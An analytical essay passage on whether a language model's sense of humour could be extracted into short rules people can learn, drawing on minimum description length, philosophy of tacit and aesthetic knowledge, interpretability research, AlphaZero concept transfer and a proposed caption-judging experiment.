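Bob Mankoff, who looked through about a thousand cartoons a week for over twenty years as cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, goes further. He concluded that "There is no algorithm for humor," according to *Cartoonist walks into a language lab…*, a 2017 post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He compares humour to consciousness, so he may mean the experience of finding something funny. If he means judging jokes, the claim can't be quite right, because a language model that picks the funnier of two jokes does so by arithmetic on its weights, which is an algorithm, however badly it works. Nobody knows how long the shortest adequate description of that algorithm would be.

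### Counting bits

Minimum description length is a method for comparing descriptions by how much they compress a set of data. Suppose a model has picked the funnier joke in each of 10,000 pairs, and somebody wants to send this record to a colleague who already has the jokes. Listing the choices takes one bit per pair, or 10,000 bits. The sender could instead send a rule, plus corrections for the pairs that the rule gets wrong. The total length is then

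$$L=L(R)+n\,H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $L(R)$ is the length of the rule in bits, $n$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is the share that the rule gets right. $H(p)$ is the average cost of the corrections per pair. It is 0 for a rule that is always right and 1 for a rule that is right half the time.

The rule *prefer the joke whose last word has two meanings that both fit* has 62 characters, which take about 500 bits at 8 bits each. Suppose it is right 62% of the time, an invented figure. The corrections then take about 9,580 bits, which brings the total to 10,080, or 80 more than the 10,000 needed to list the choices. At 82% accuracy, the corrections would take only about 6,800 bits, so a description could use up to 3,200 bits, or 400 characters (around 70 words), before listing the choices became shorter.

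The allowance is $n(1-H(p))$, so it grows in proportion to the data.

| Pairs of jokes | Allowance at 62% accuracy | Allowance at 82% accuracy | The 82% allowance as English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 420 bits | 3,200 bits | 70 words |
| 100,000 | 4,200 bits | 32,000 bits | 670 words |
| 1,000,000 | 42,000 bits | 320,000 bits | 6,700 words |
| 10,000,000 | 420,000 bits | 3,200,000 bits | 67,000 words |

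At about 12,000 pairs, the 500-bit rule that is right 62% of the time starts to save more bits than it takes to state, although it is no more accurate than before. If a rule about humour doesn't save that many bits on a small collection of jokes, the collection may be too small.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. A description of 67,000 words would pay, but it would be as long as a novel, and nobody could keep it in mind while reading a joke. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat good explanations as a kind of compression, because they exploit regularities in what they explain. But they point out that a zip file also compresses its contents, and it doesn't obviously help anyone understand them. (The weights of the largest Llama model are a description too, in this sense. They take up about 6.5 trillion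 bits, so at 82% accuracy they would start to pay at about 20 trillion pairs of jokes.)

People can understand a long description, though, if they can learn and use its parts one at a time. A text of 6,700 words is the length of a long magazine article, and students learn from textbooks many times longer. So the argument's first premise is too strict if "short" means a sentence or two, but more plausible if it means something like a handbook.

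One short description of a model's choices seems to save more bits than it takes to write down. Fettach and colleagues fitted a formula to models' picks in *Cards Against Humanity*, using only a card's topic and its place in the list. With 15 topics and ten places, the formula needs 25 numbers, or 400 bits at 16 bits each. Recording a choice among ten cards takes 3.32 bits without any rule. The formula's best guess matched Grok 4's pick 36.1% of the time, and using that guess reduces the figure to about 2.97 bits. Over 4,947 rounds this saves about 1,750 bits, more than four times the length of the formula. For GPT-5.2, the guess was right 17.1% of the time and saves about 170 bits, which is less than the formula's 400.

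So part of Grok 4's behaviour has a short, readable description, though hardly anyone would call it a theory of humour.

### Facts that the reader already has

The rule about two meanings can be only 62 characters long because its readers already know English. Someone who didn't know that a suit can be a court case couldn't apply it to the tailor. The argument's second premise, that humour requires a vast stock of knowledge, is hard to dispute. According to Language Log, cartoons in *The New Yorker* rely on readers' knowledge of rats in mazes, men marooned on islands, St Peter's gate and corporate culture. People who don't get a cartoon either lack the relevant knowledge or can't tell which part of their knowledge is relevant.

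How much the necessary facts add to a description depends on whether the reader already knows them. Suppose they would take 8 million bits (one megabyte) to write down. At 82% accuracy, the facts and a 500-bit rule together would start to save more bits than they take up at about 25 million pairs of jokes. For a reader who already knows the facts, the description needs only the rule, and the saving would start at about 1,600 pairs.

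This step of the argument is wrong, or at least hasty. A short description of humour does leave out most of what a model uses, but that matters only if readers can't supply it themselves. A recipe, for example, doesn't need to explain what an egg is because its readers already know.

There is some reason to think that the principle and the facts are separable. A Language Log post describes a hypothetical network trained from scratch on the magazine's 80,000 or so cartoons, some with their captions swapped, to tell the real pairings from the false ones. The prospects are poor, according to the post, because the network would have to learn about pictures, language and humour all at once. People learn most of what they need elsewhere, so they may have fairly little to learn about humour in particular.

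Networks can also keep a procedure separate from the material it works on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the induction head, a mechanism that completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains "Michael" again. One attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". A second head, in a later layer, finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. The same mechanism works on Harry Potter and on random strings of tokens, so it doesn't depend on facts about basketball.

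A mechanism for puns might be equally general. Researchers could test this with made-up words. They could tell the model that a "blick" is both a type of hat and a type of loan, then ask it to rate how funny this sentence is: "The hatter went to the bank because he needed a blick." In a second version, a blick would be a type of hat and a type of fish, which ruins the joke. If the model reliably rated the first version funnier across many such words, it would be applying something more general than stored facts about particular puns.

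But the rule about two meanings depends on the word "fit", and somebody still has to judge how well "suit" or "brief" fits the tailor sentence. The rule may be short only because its readers use their own sense of humour to apply it, and that sense of humour is what the rule was supposed to describe.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that people cannot put much of what they know into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still go on cycling. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. Almost any description of a person fits millions of others. The British police used a file of 550 facial features to build likenesses from witnesses' memories, and even then the picture was only one clue among several.

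His explanation is that people rely on such details while attending to something else. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Similarly, someone who laughs at "suit" is attending to the joke, not to whatever clues made it work.

People's inability to state what they know about humour is only weak evidence that humour has no short description, because knowledge can have a simple description that someone else can find even when its owner can't state it. In one of the experiments that Polanyi cites, researchers briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but when the researchers asked which ones these were, they named the wrong ones. The researchers had the correct list all along, and it was presumably quite short.

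Polanyi grants that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts behind cycling or swimming, although he thinks such studies are always incomplete. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, he says that a skilful performance follows rules that are "not known as such to the person following them". Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to distrust self-reports from comedians and language models, but a weaker reason to think that an outside researcher with access to every activation in a model would find no short description of humour.

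Polanyi's remarks on teaching are more of a problem for anyone who wants a short rule. He says instructions leave a gap that pupils have to close by their own intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher couldn't say. A reader who decides whether both meanings "fit" closes the same kind of gap. The gap may be wider for writing jokes than for judging them. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) says no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. If comedy is similar, there could be a short rule for recognising that "suit" works but none for thinking of it.

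### Lists that never settle the matter

Some concepts may be hard to describe for reasons unrelated to the length of the description. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, Sibley (1959) argues that people need taste to apply words such as "delicate", "graceful" and "garish", and that no list of ordinary features, such as colours and curves, guarantees that such a word applies.

Sibley contrasts aesthetic words such as "delicate" with "intelligent". The list of signs of intelligence is open-ended, but a person who shows enough of them is undeniably intelligent, and being good at chess never counts against it. Delicacy works differently, because a pale colour can make one painting delicate and spoil another. Ordinary features can only rule an aesthetic word out. For example, a painting of a couple of pale bars on a pale background can't be garish. Sibley denies that this is "simply a question of extreme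 complexity", because he thinks naming every shade and curve wouldn't help.

"Funny" looks like a similar word. Brevity makes one joke work but would ruin another that depends on a long, pointless build-up. Theories of humour are also better at ruling out "spoon" than at guaranteeing that "suit" will get a laugh, as Sibley's view would suggest. However, he sets aside personal liking and concentrates on the ability to notice things, so his argument applies more directly to calling a joke witty than to voting for it.

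Sibley's claim can't be fully true of a language model's verdicts. The model turns tokens into a rating by arithmetic, so some condition in entirely non-aesthetic terms guarantees a rating of 7 or more, though that condition is extremely long. A defender of Sibley could accept this and reply that the model isn't exercising taste at all. Sibley describes a man without any taste who works out rules by shrewd observation and often says the right thing, but a slight change in the object may ruin his calculations at any time. He closely resembles the models that went on accepting puns after someone had replaced the word the pun depended on.

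Still, a description can be useful without guaranteeing anything. If Sibley is correct, any rules the tasteless man uses will have exceptions that no further rule removes, but they would compress a record of other people's judgements even if they were right only 82% of the time.

*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) extends Sibley's thesis, arguing that people have no rational basis for comparing even very similar works, because the qualities they would want to compare have no common measure. On this view, nobody could justify preferring "suit" to "brief". But preferences can be predictable without being justified. Tikhonov and Ivanov used 17 aspects of humour to correctly predict 83% of Reddit users' choices between jokes.

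Their list has a weakness that Sibley's followers would recognise. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, which defends his view, observes that people can often define aesthetic concepts in terms of one another. The 17 aspects include "fresh perspective", "clever analogies" and "subtlety over obviousness", and applying these also takes taste, which a language model had to supply. In one joke, someone pays a dollar to put air in their tyres, which used to be free, and blames inflation. The model gave it full marks for wordplay and none for subverting expectations. An incongruity theorist would surely object to the second score, and the list's one-line definitions don't settle who is right.

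### More than one audience

The results of Tikhonov and Ivanov's paper, subtitled "Humor Is an Audience", suggest that there may be several kinds of humour to describe, depending on the audience. Besides the votes on Reddit and the choices of paid assessors, they used 2,543 comparisons by visitors to Humor Arena, a website that shows people pairs of jokes written by language models. They fitted a separate set of weights for the 17 aspects to each audience's choices, then tested how well each set predicted the choices of all three audiences. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would score 50.

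| Weights fitted to | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid assessors | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

The three audiences' tastes partly overlap. If they were the same, the rows would look much alike, and if they had nothing in common, only the diagonal would be above 50. Reddit's weights are nearly useless for the other two audiences, but the paid assessors' weights predict Reddit's votes better than the assessors' own choices. Perhaps the assessors' choices were noisier, or the pairs from Reddit were easier. Tikhonov and Ivanov report that a clear punchline and subverted expectations mattered in every set, while some other aspects mattered only to a particular community.

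These differences affect how long a description must be, because a single rule can't match the preferences of two audiences that disagree. Suppose two equally large groups prefer different jokes in 30% of pairs. A rule that doesn't account for the audience will match only one group's preference in each of those pairs, so it can't be right more than 85% of the time, however long it is.

A description that includes the audience could still be fairly short. The 17 aspects and their definitions come to about 1,700 characters, or roughly 14,000 bits. The weights for one audience are 17 numbers, or 272 bits at 16 bits each. Each additional audience adds only another 272 bits if it cares about the same things to different degrees. An audience that cares about other things, or shares references that nobody else knows, would add much more.

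(By the standard of minimum description length, the list doesn't pay yet. At 77% accuracy it saves about 0.22 bits per comparison, so Humor Arena would need more than 60,000 comparisons to justify it. A thriftier way of encoding English would lower that number considerably.)

*Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) supports the idea that people differ in their weights. The researchers represented each person's sense of humour as a vector, based on ratings of how funny single words are, and grouped the vectors into five clusters. The clustering didn't use age or gender, but two clusters differed significantly in age and two in gender. To check whether these differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the raters into random groups of the same sizes ten million times. They chose five clusters by a rule of thumb and found similar clusters with other numbers, so the study doesn't show that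 there are exactly five senses of humour. Jokes may also divide people in other ways, because they require much more background knowledge than single words.

Some disagreement about humour has no description. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite a collection of puns on which annotators' agreement was about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste, and part comes from annotators being tired, bored or careless, which no rule can predict.

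A language model was trained on text by all of these audiences and may be able to imitate each of them when prompted. If so, its knowledge of humour could include many sets of preferences, so anyone who extracts a sense of humour from the model should state which prompt they used.

### Compact algorithms and piles of tricks

The small network that learned modular addition is the best evidence that networks can find short rules on their own. Beckmann and Queloz describe how it learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Networks made this change only when training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions. Related work found that a network's complexity, on measures such as minimum description length,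 falls when it starts to generalise.

Listing the answers to all 12,769 sums in the table would take about 87,000 bits. The rule *add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more* takes about 500 bits, the same as the rule about two meanings, and is always right. The network uses a different method, whose explanation is a bit longer but still fits on a page. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, adds the rotations, and combines the results from five circles that turn at different speeds.

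Large language models are much less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz say that these models normally use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, even addition. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. Together they produce 95. To complete a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Preliminary work on a network trained on Othello suggests that even its apparently neat representation of the board comes from many small rules. One rule applies only when someone has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state.

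Claude doesn't add using the short rule taught in school. So even if a task has a short rule, a model may not follow it. People look for simple principles partly because they can't hold a thousand separate tricks in mind, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, but a large network can store that many.

A network's mechanism for recognising humour is probably even less tidy, since jokes don't all follow one exact rule. The experiments with puns suggest that stock patterns, similar sounds, related meanings and the wording of the question all influence a model's judgement. Beckmann and Queloz mention work by Minder and colleagues (2025) that found features for detecting jokes, but dozens of separate mechanisms could feed into such a feature.

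They also describe a case that might explain some of the odder results. In tests of logical reasoning, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is can override it. A model could likewise have a good check for double meanings that mechanisms responding to the sentence's layout override. That would explain why it accepts "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick". If so, suppressing the mechanisms that respond to layout should make the model better at rejecting ruined puns.

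Parallel mechanisms are a bigger obstacle to a short description of how a model chooses than to one of what it chooses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. "It adds the numbers" predicts Claude's answer to 36 plus 59 but is wrong about the steps Claude takes. Similarly, a short rule about jokes might predict most of a model's choices even if dozens of mechanisms produce them.

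### How much accuracy a page buys

People may need only a partial account of humour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise, and the right precision depends on what people want to do with the explanation. So it makes little sense to ask whether humour has a short description without stating how accurate the description has to be.

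Ayonrinde and Jaburi also name the hope behind interpretability, the "principle of explanatory optimism". The strong version is, roughly, that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. They offer no argument that it is true, and they say that interpretability is in serious trouble if even a weaker version is false.

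Researchers could at least measure how much more accurately longer rules predict a model's choices between jokes. They could collect the model's choices on 100,000 pairs of jokes and look for the best rule that fits in one sentence, one paragraph, one page and ten pages. People would then use each rule to predict the model's choices on new pairs, while a control group made predictions without a rule. Any inconsistency in the model's choices when it sees the same pair again would limit how accurate a rule could be.

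If a page of rules took people most of the way to that limit, the fifth claim would be false for practical purposes, even if the network contained a thousand mechanisms. If each extra page added only a fraction of a percentage point, the model's knowledge would look much more like a collection of special cases. A poor result would be harder to interpret than a good one because the researchers might have missed a better rule, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a general method for finding the best explanation infeasible. On present evidence, it seems quite likely that a page of rules would get people part of the way to the limit, but unlikely that it would get them nearly all the way.

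## Whether people could learn from what is extracted

The last of the six claims is that a true statement of what a model knows might still be of no use to anyone. The best evidence against this comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught four of the world's strongest players ideas extracted from AlphaZero's neural network. Bau cites this study in *In Defense of Curiosity*.

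### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The search records the line of play AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected.

Schut and colleagues used these records to look for concepts, which they treat as directions in the network's activations. If a concept was the reason for the chosen line, its reading should be higher along that line than along a worse one. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same depth of a worse line. The researchers looked for the vector $v$ that solves

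$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the total size of the numbers in $v$, ignoring their signs. Making it small pushes most of them to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. (As written, a vector of zeros would be a solution, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap.)

Suppose the activations have only two numbers. On the chosen line they are $(3, 1)$ at the first step and $(4, 2)$ at the second, and on the worse line they are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. With a minimum gap of 1, the solution is $v=(0.5, 0)$. The first number is higher by 2 on the chosen line at both steps, so a weight of 0.5 gives a gap of 1. The second number doesn't help, so its weight is 0.

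To find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also concentrated on layers where activations from AlphaZero's games varied along more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in layer 19). This difference suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something human play lacks, but it doesn't show what that is.

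### Discarding most of them

The method produces a lot of vectors, and many either represent ideas that players already know or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was teachable, meaning that a learner who is taught it does better on new cases than one who isn't.

The students at this stage were networks. For each concept, the researchers collected positions that illustrated it. They used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions, with the finished program's moves as the answers, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

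The students learned much more from the concept positions. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. But the students who trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions, so part of the advantage may be that the concept positions were better training material for chess in general. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

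The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from $k$ basic directions taken from human games, then from $k$ directions taken from AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_\beta\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_\gamma\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do, but it doesn't prove that no grandmaster has thought of the concept.

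### Four grandmasters

All four players had held world championship titles. Each got three or four concepts, different from the other players', and first solved four puzzles per concept. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, the players solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
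|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The pages for Bau's course give other figures. Bau Lab's *Week 10* has the grandmasters rising from 40% to 65% on one concept, which can't be a real score if one player solved four puzzles on it.)

Nobody gave the players a rule or a name for what they were learning. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move slightly weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice its queen and still come out better. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to push a pawn away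 from its own king.

Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit much of chess, and they concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, the score of the grandmaster who studied the concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. The players could reuse what they had learned without running AlphaZero, but the study didn't produce a readable statement of it.

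The results are encouraging but limited. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit their totals give at least 0.32.

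A bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, though the researchers did compare their network students with others trained on random positions. Perhaps any set of AlphaZero's moves would have helped the grandmasters as much, by prompting them to look for stranger ideas. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level already look for such ideas routinely. They call the study a proof of concept.

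Daniel Filan complained that people had learned from Go programs' moves and not from their internals. The chess grandmasters also learned from moves. AlphaZero's activations only determined which positions they saw, and because the study had no control group that saw random positions, nobody can tell whether that selection helped.

People can learn a lot from a machine's moves without any explanation of them. *Week 10* describes a study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, the players made better decisions and began to play more moves that no professional had played before. The timing doesn't prove that AlphaGo caused this, but the improvement is a reason to compare what people learn from any extracted lesson with what they learn from just watching the machine.

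### Why jokes are a harder subject

Agreement with AlphaZero is a reasonable measure of progress at chess because chess games have winners and AlphaZero is better than any grandmaster. A pupil who comes to agree with a language model about jokes may not have made progress. For example, a pupil who learned to choose like DeepSeek-V3.2 would learn to pick the third card. An audience has to judge the pupil's progress instead, and a lesson that improves the pupil's score with one audience may lower it with another.

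People can also learn from a model only if its knowledge goes beyond their own. The caption model that Vural and colleagues trained was about ten percentage points better than non-experts at picking the more popular caption, so non-experts might learn something from it. The professional captionist did better than the model on that task and so had nothing to learn from it. For humour, then, ordinary readers are probably the most promising learners. In chess, the learners had to be champions, because only they were close enough to AlphaZero's level to follow its ideas.

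It is also harder to show that extracted knowledge is new. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, even though it never saw a human game. A language model learned about jokes from text that people wrote, so much more of its knowledge should be familiar, and very possibly all of it is known to somebody. Schut and colleagues' novelty filter would help little, because a language model has no equivalent of games played without human influence.

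But a lesson doesn't have to be new to humanity to be useful. A model has been trained on more reactions to jokes than any comedian has read, and may have learned regularities in them that no one person has noticed. Most pupils would also be happy to learn something that a good caption editor already knows. A better filter for humour would keep any lesson that adds to the advice in a decent book on comedy writing.

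Captions are also rarely as funny the second time, and analysing them may not help, whereas the best move in a chess position stays the same however often a player returns to it. The grandmasters studied the same puzzles they had just attempted, but someone who did this with captions might end up disliking the good ones. Any test after the lesson therefore has to use new cartoons, and both groups should see the same number, because people may tire of captions in general.

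Schut and colleagues' search for concepts could be easier to adapt to humour. Researchers could replace the chosen and rejected moves with pairs of captions for the same cartoon, one that the model rates highly and one that it doesn't. They could then look for a sparse vector along which the model's activations are higher for the highly rated caption across many pairs. They could show people the pairs that fit this vector best, without having to say what the pairs have in common.

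### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues point out that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one. A new concept may therefore need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the same argument about AI generally in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. For example, a model's concept of a good answer probably differs from a person's, and calling both "good" hides the difference.

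To make such a word, researchers add a token to the model's vocabulary. They write prompts containing the new word and pair each with two responses, one that has the intended quality and one that lacks it. Training adjusts only the new word's vector, until the word makes the first kind of response more likely. The existing weights don't change, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

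Most of their experiments gave the model a human concept, such as variety. When they asked one of Google's Gemma models to guess a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. A new word for variety made the model's guesses much more diverse. Such a word might stop a chatbot from repeating the same 25 jokes, but it wouldn't teach anyone about humour.

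Another experiment went in the opposite direction. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" the new word. Asked for an "extremely not" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to provide anything unsafe. A person can learn from this that Gemma tends to score refusals low.

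The follow-up, by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what its new words meant. The researchers then replaced the word in a prompt with the model's own description and checked whether the description had the same effect. They measured the effect as the share of a gap that it closed:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{ordinary score}}$$

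The table shows four of their seven concepts and the average for all seven.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions generally worked well. The exception in the table is the habit of using "like" a lot, which the new word produced perfectly but the model's description mostly didn't. This is odd, because the habit is a very simple concept.

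Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean a single-sentence answer, and Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for that word. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since few people would understand it as a request to be brief.

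"Lack" illustrates the sixth claim well. It is a readable English word that captures something about how two models behave, but it would teach a person almost nothing. A description of humour could have the same fault, and testing it only on models wouldn't reveal this.

The main experiments in the two papers cover topics such as length, flattery, refusals and references to islands, but not humour. Extending them to humour wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could have a model score its own captions, train a word for *funny by this model's standards*, and ask the model to define it. They could then test whether the definition helped people tell which of two captions the model had written with the word in its prompt. If it didn't, the definition would be no more useful to people than "lack".

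### Readable hypotheses from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features, offer another way to get statements that people can read, but their record is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using these features did no better than those using the original activations. Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to mention something worked better than strengthening the matching feature.

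Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these tests used autoencoders for the wrong job, since the researchers in each test already knew which concept they wanted. Autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, because they supply a long list of candidates. The concept that turns out to matter may still be a familiar one. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts how many people click on a headline. People could plausibly use a language model to make this kind of discovery about humour.

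*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a three-step method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. For captions, it would go like this:

1. Turn each caption into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
2. Use a statistical model to select the few features that best predict which captions people voted for.
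3. Show a language model some captions that strongly activate each of these features and some that don't activate it at all, and have it describe the difference in a sentence.

An invented example of such a sentence, for the caption about the amoeba's two seats, is "the speaker treats something impossible as a minor nuisance". A person could understand this, look for the same thing in other captions, and try it when writing one.

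The second step can control for factors that researchers already know about. If voters prefer short captions, for example, many features that are common in short captions will look important. Including caption length in the statistical model would leave only features that predict votes among captions of similar length.

Testing the sentences requires new captions. If 1,000 features had nothing to do with votes, about 50 would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and a fluent language model could describe every one. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats generating hypotheses and testing them as separate steps, and also trains the autoencoder on a separate body of text.

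The concepts extracted so far vary in how interesting they are. Peng and colleagues list concepts that autoencoders learned from news headlines, including protests, direct requests and cats. The concepts they list from speeches in the US Congress include criticism of Congress for its inaction, but also "a person named Katie or Kathryn". Their examples include no jokes. The nearest equivalent for humour is Tikhonov and Ivanov's list of 17 aspects, which they made without an autoencoder and didn't try teaching to people.

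Rules that predict an audience's votes describe the audience, and the model supplies only the terms in which the rules are stated. To describe what the model knows, researchers would need rules that predict the model's choices. The best rules to teach would be those that predict both, since they would describe the model and also help a pupil please an audience.

### An experiment with captions

A test of whether people can learn humour from a model could borrow most of its design from the chess study and add the missing controls. Each participant would see pairs of captions for the same cartoon and guess which one the public preferred. They would then have a lesson and try again with new cartoons. The researchers would assign people at random to one of four lessons, all of the same length:

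- a page of rules extracted from the model
- a page of ordinary advice on writing captions
- 40 pairs of captions chosen because they illustrate the model's concepts, with the public's favourite marked
- 40 random pairs, with the favourite marked

The first lesson would be compared with the second, and the third with the fourth. The random pairs are essential because anyone who sees 40 correct answers will learn a bit about what readers of *The New Yorker* like. Half the participants would get set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for an effect of the lesson.

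The choice of caption pairs also matters. If the votes are nearly level, even the professional captionist does badly, and no lesson could show an effect. If one caption is obviously hopeless, everybody picks the winner before the lesson. The researchers could select pairs where two random halves of the voters agree on the winner and untrained people are right about 60% of the time.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people who get ordinary advice are right 60% of the time afterwards and those who get the extracted rules are right 65% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs

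$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

judgements, which for $p_1=0.60$ and $p_2=0.65$ is about 1,470. (The chess players' rise from 25% to 47% is far easier to detect, but by the same formula it would take about 70 puzzles before the lesson and 70 after, and they had just over 50 of each.)

The formula assumes independent judgements, but judgements by the same person are correlated because some people are better at this than others. If each person judges $m$ pairs and the correlation between any two of their judgements is $\rho$, the number of judgements needed is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The table uses $\rho = 0.05$, which is a guess.

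| Pairs per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| 10 | 2,130 | 213 |
| 30 | 3,600 | 120 |
| 100 | 8,750 | 88 |

Giving each person more pairs soon stops helping. Even if each person could judge an unlimited number of pairs, each group would need more than 73 people. The test before the lesson partly makes up for this, since researchers can compare how much each person improved, regardless of how good they were at the start. Captions cause a similar problem. If everyone judged the same 20 pairs, one pair that happened to suit the rules would count hundreds of times, so the experiment should use several hundred pairs.

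*Week 10* tells students that even a study of three to five people is valuable. That is good advice for testing whether anyone understands the rules, but five people are too few to detect a five-point improvement.

If people learned from the extracted examples but not from the extracted rules, humour would be like AlphaZero's chess, in that people could learn what the model knows though nobody had put it into words. If people learned from neither, the fault could lie with them or with the extraction. The researchers could find out which by giving the same page of rules to a weaker language model. If the rules didn't help the weaker model either, they probably contained little knowledge. If they helped the weaker model but not the people, that would directly support the sixth claim, and somebody should check the page for words like "lack".
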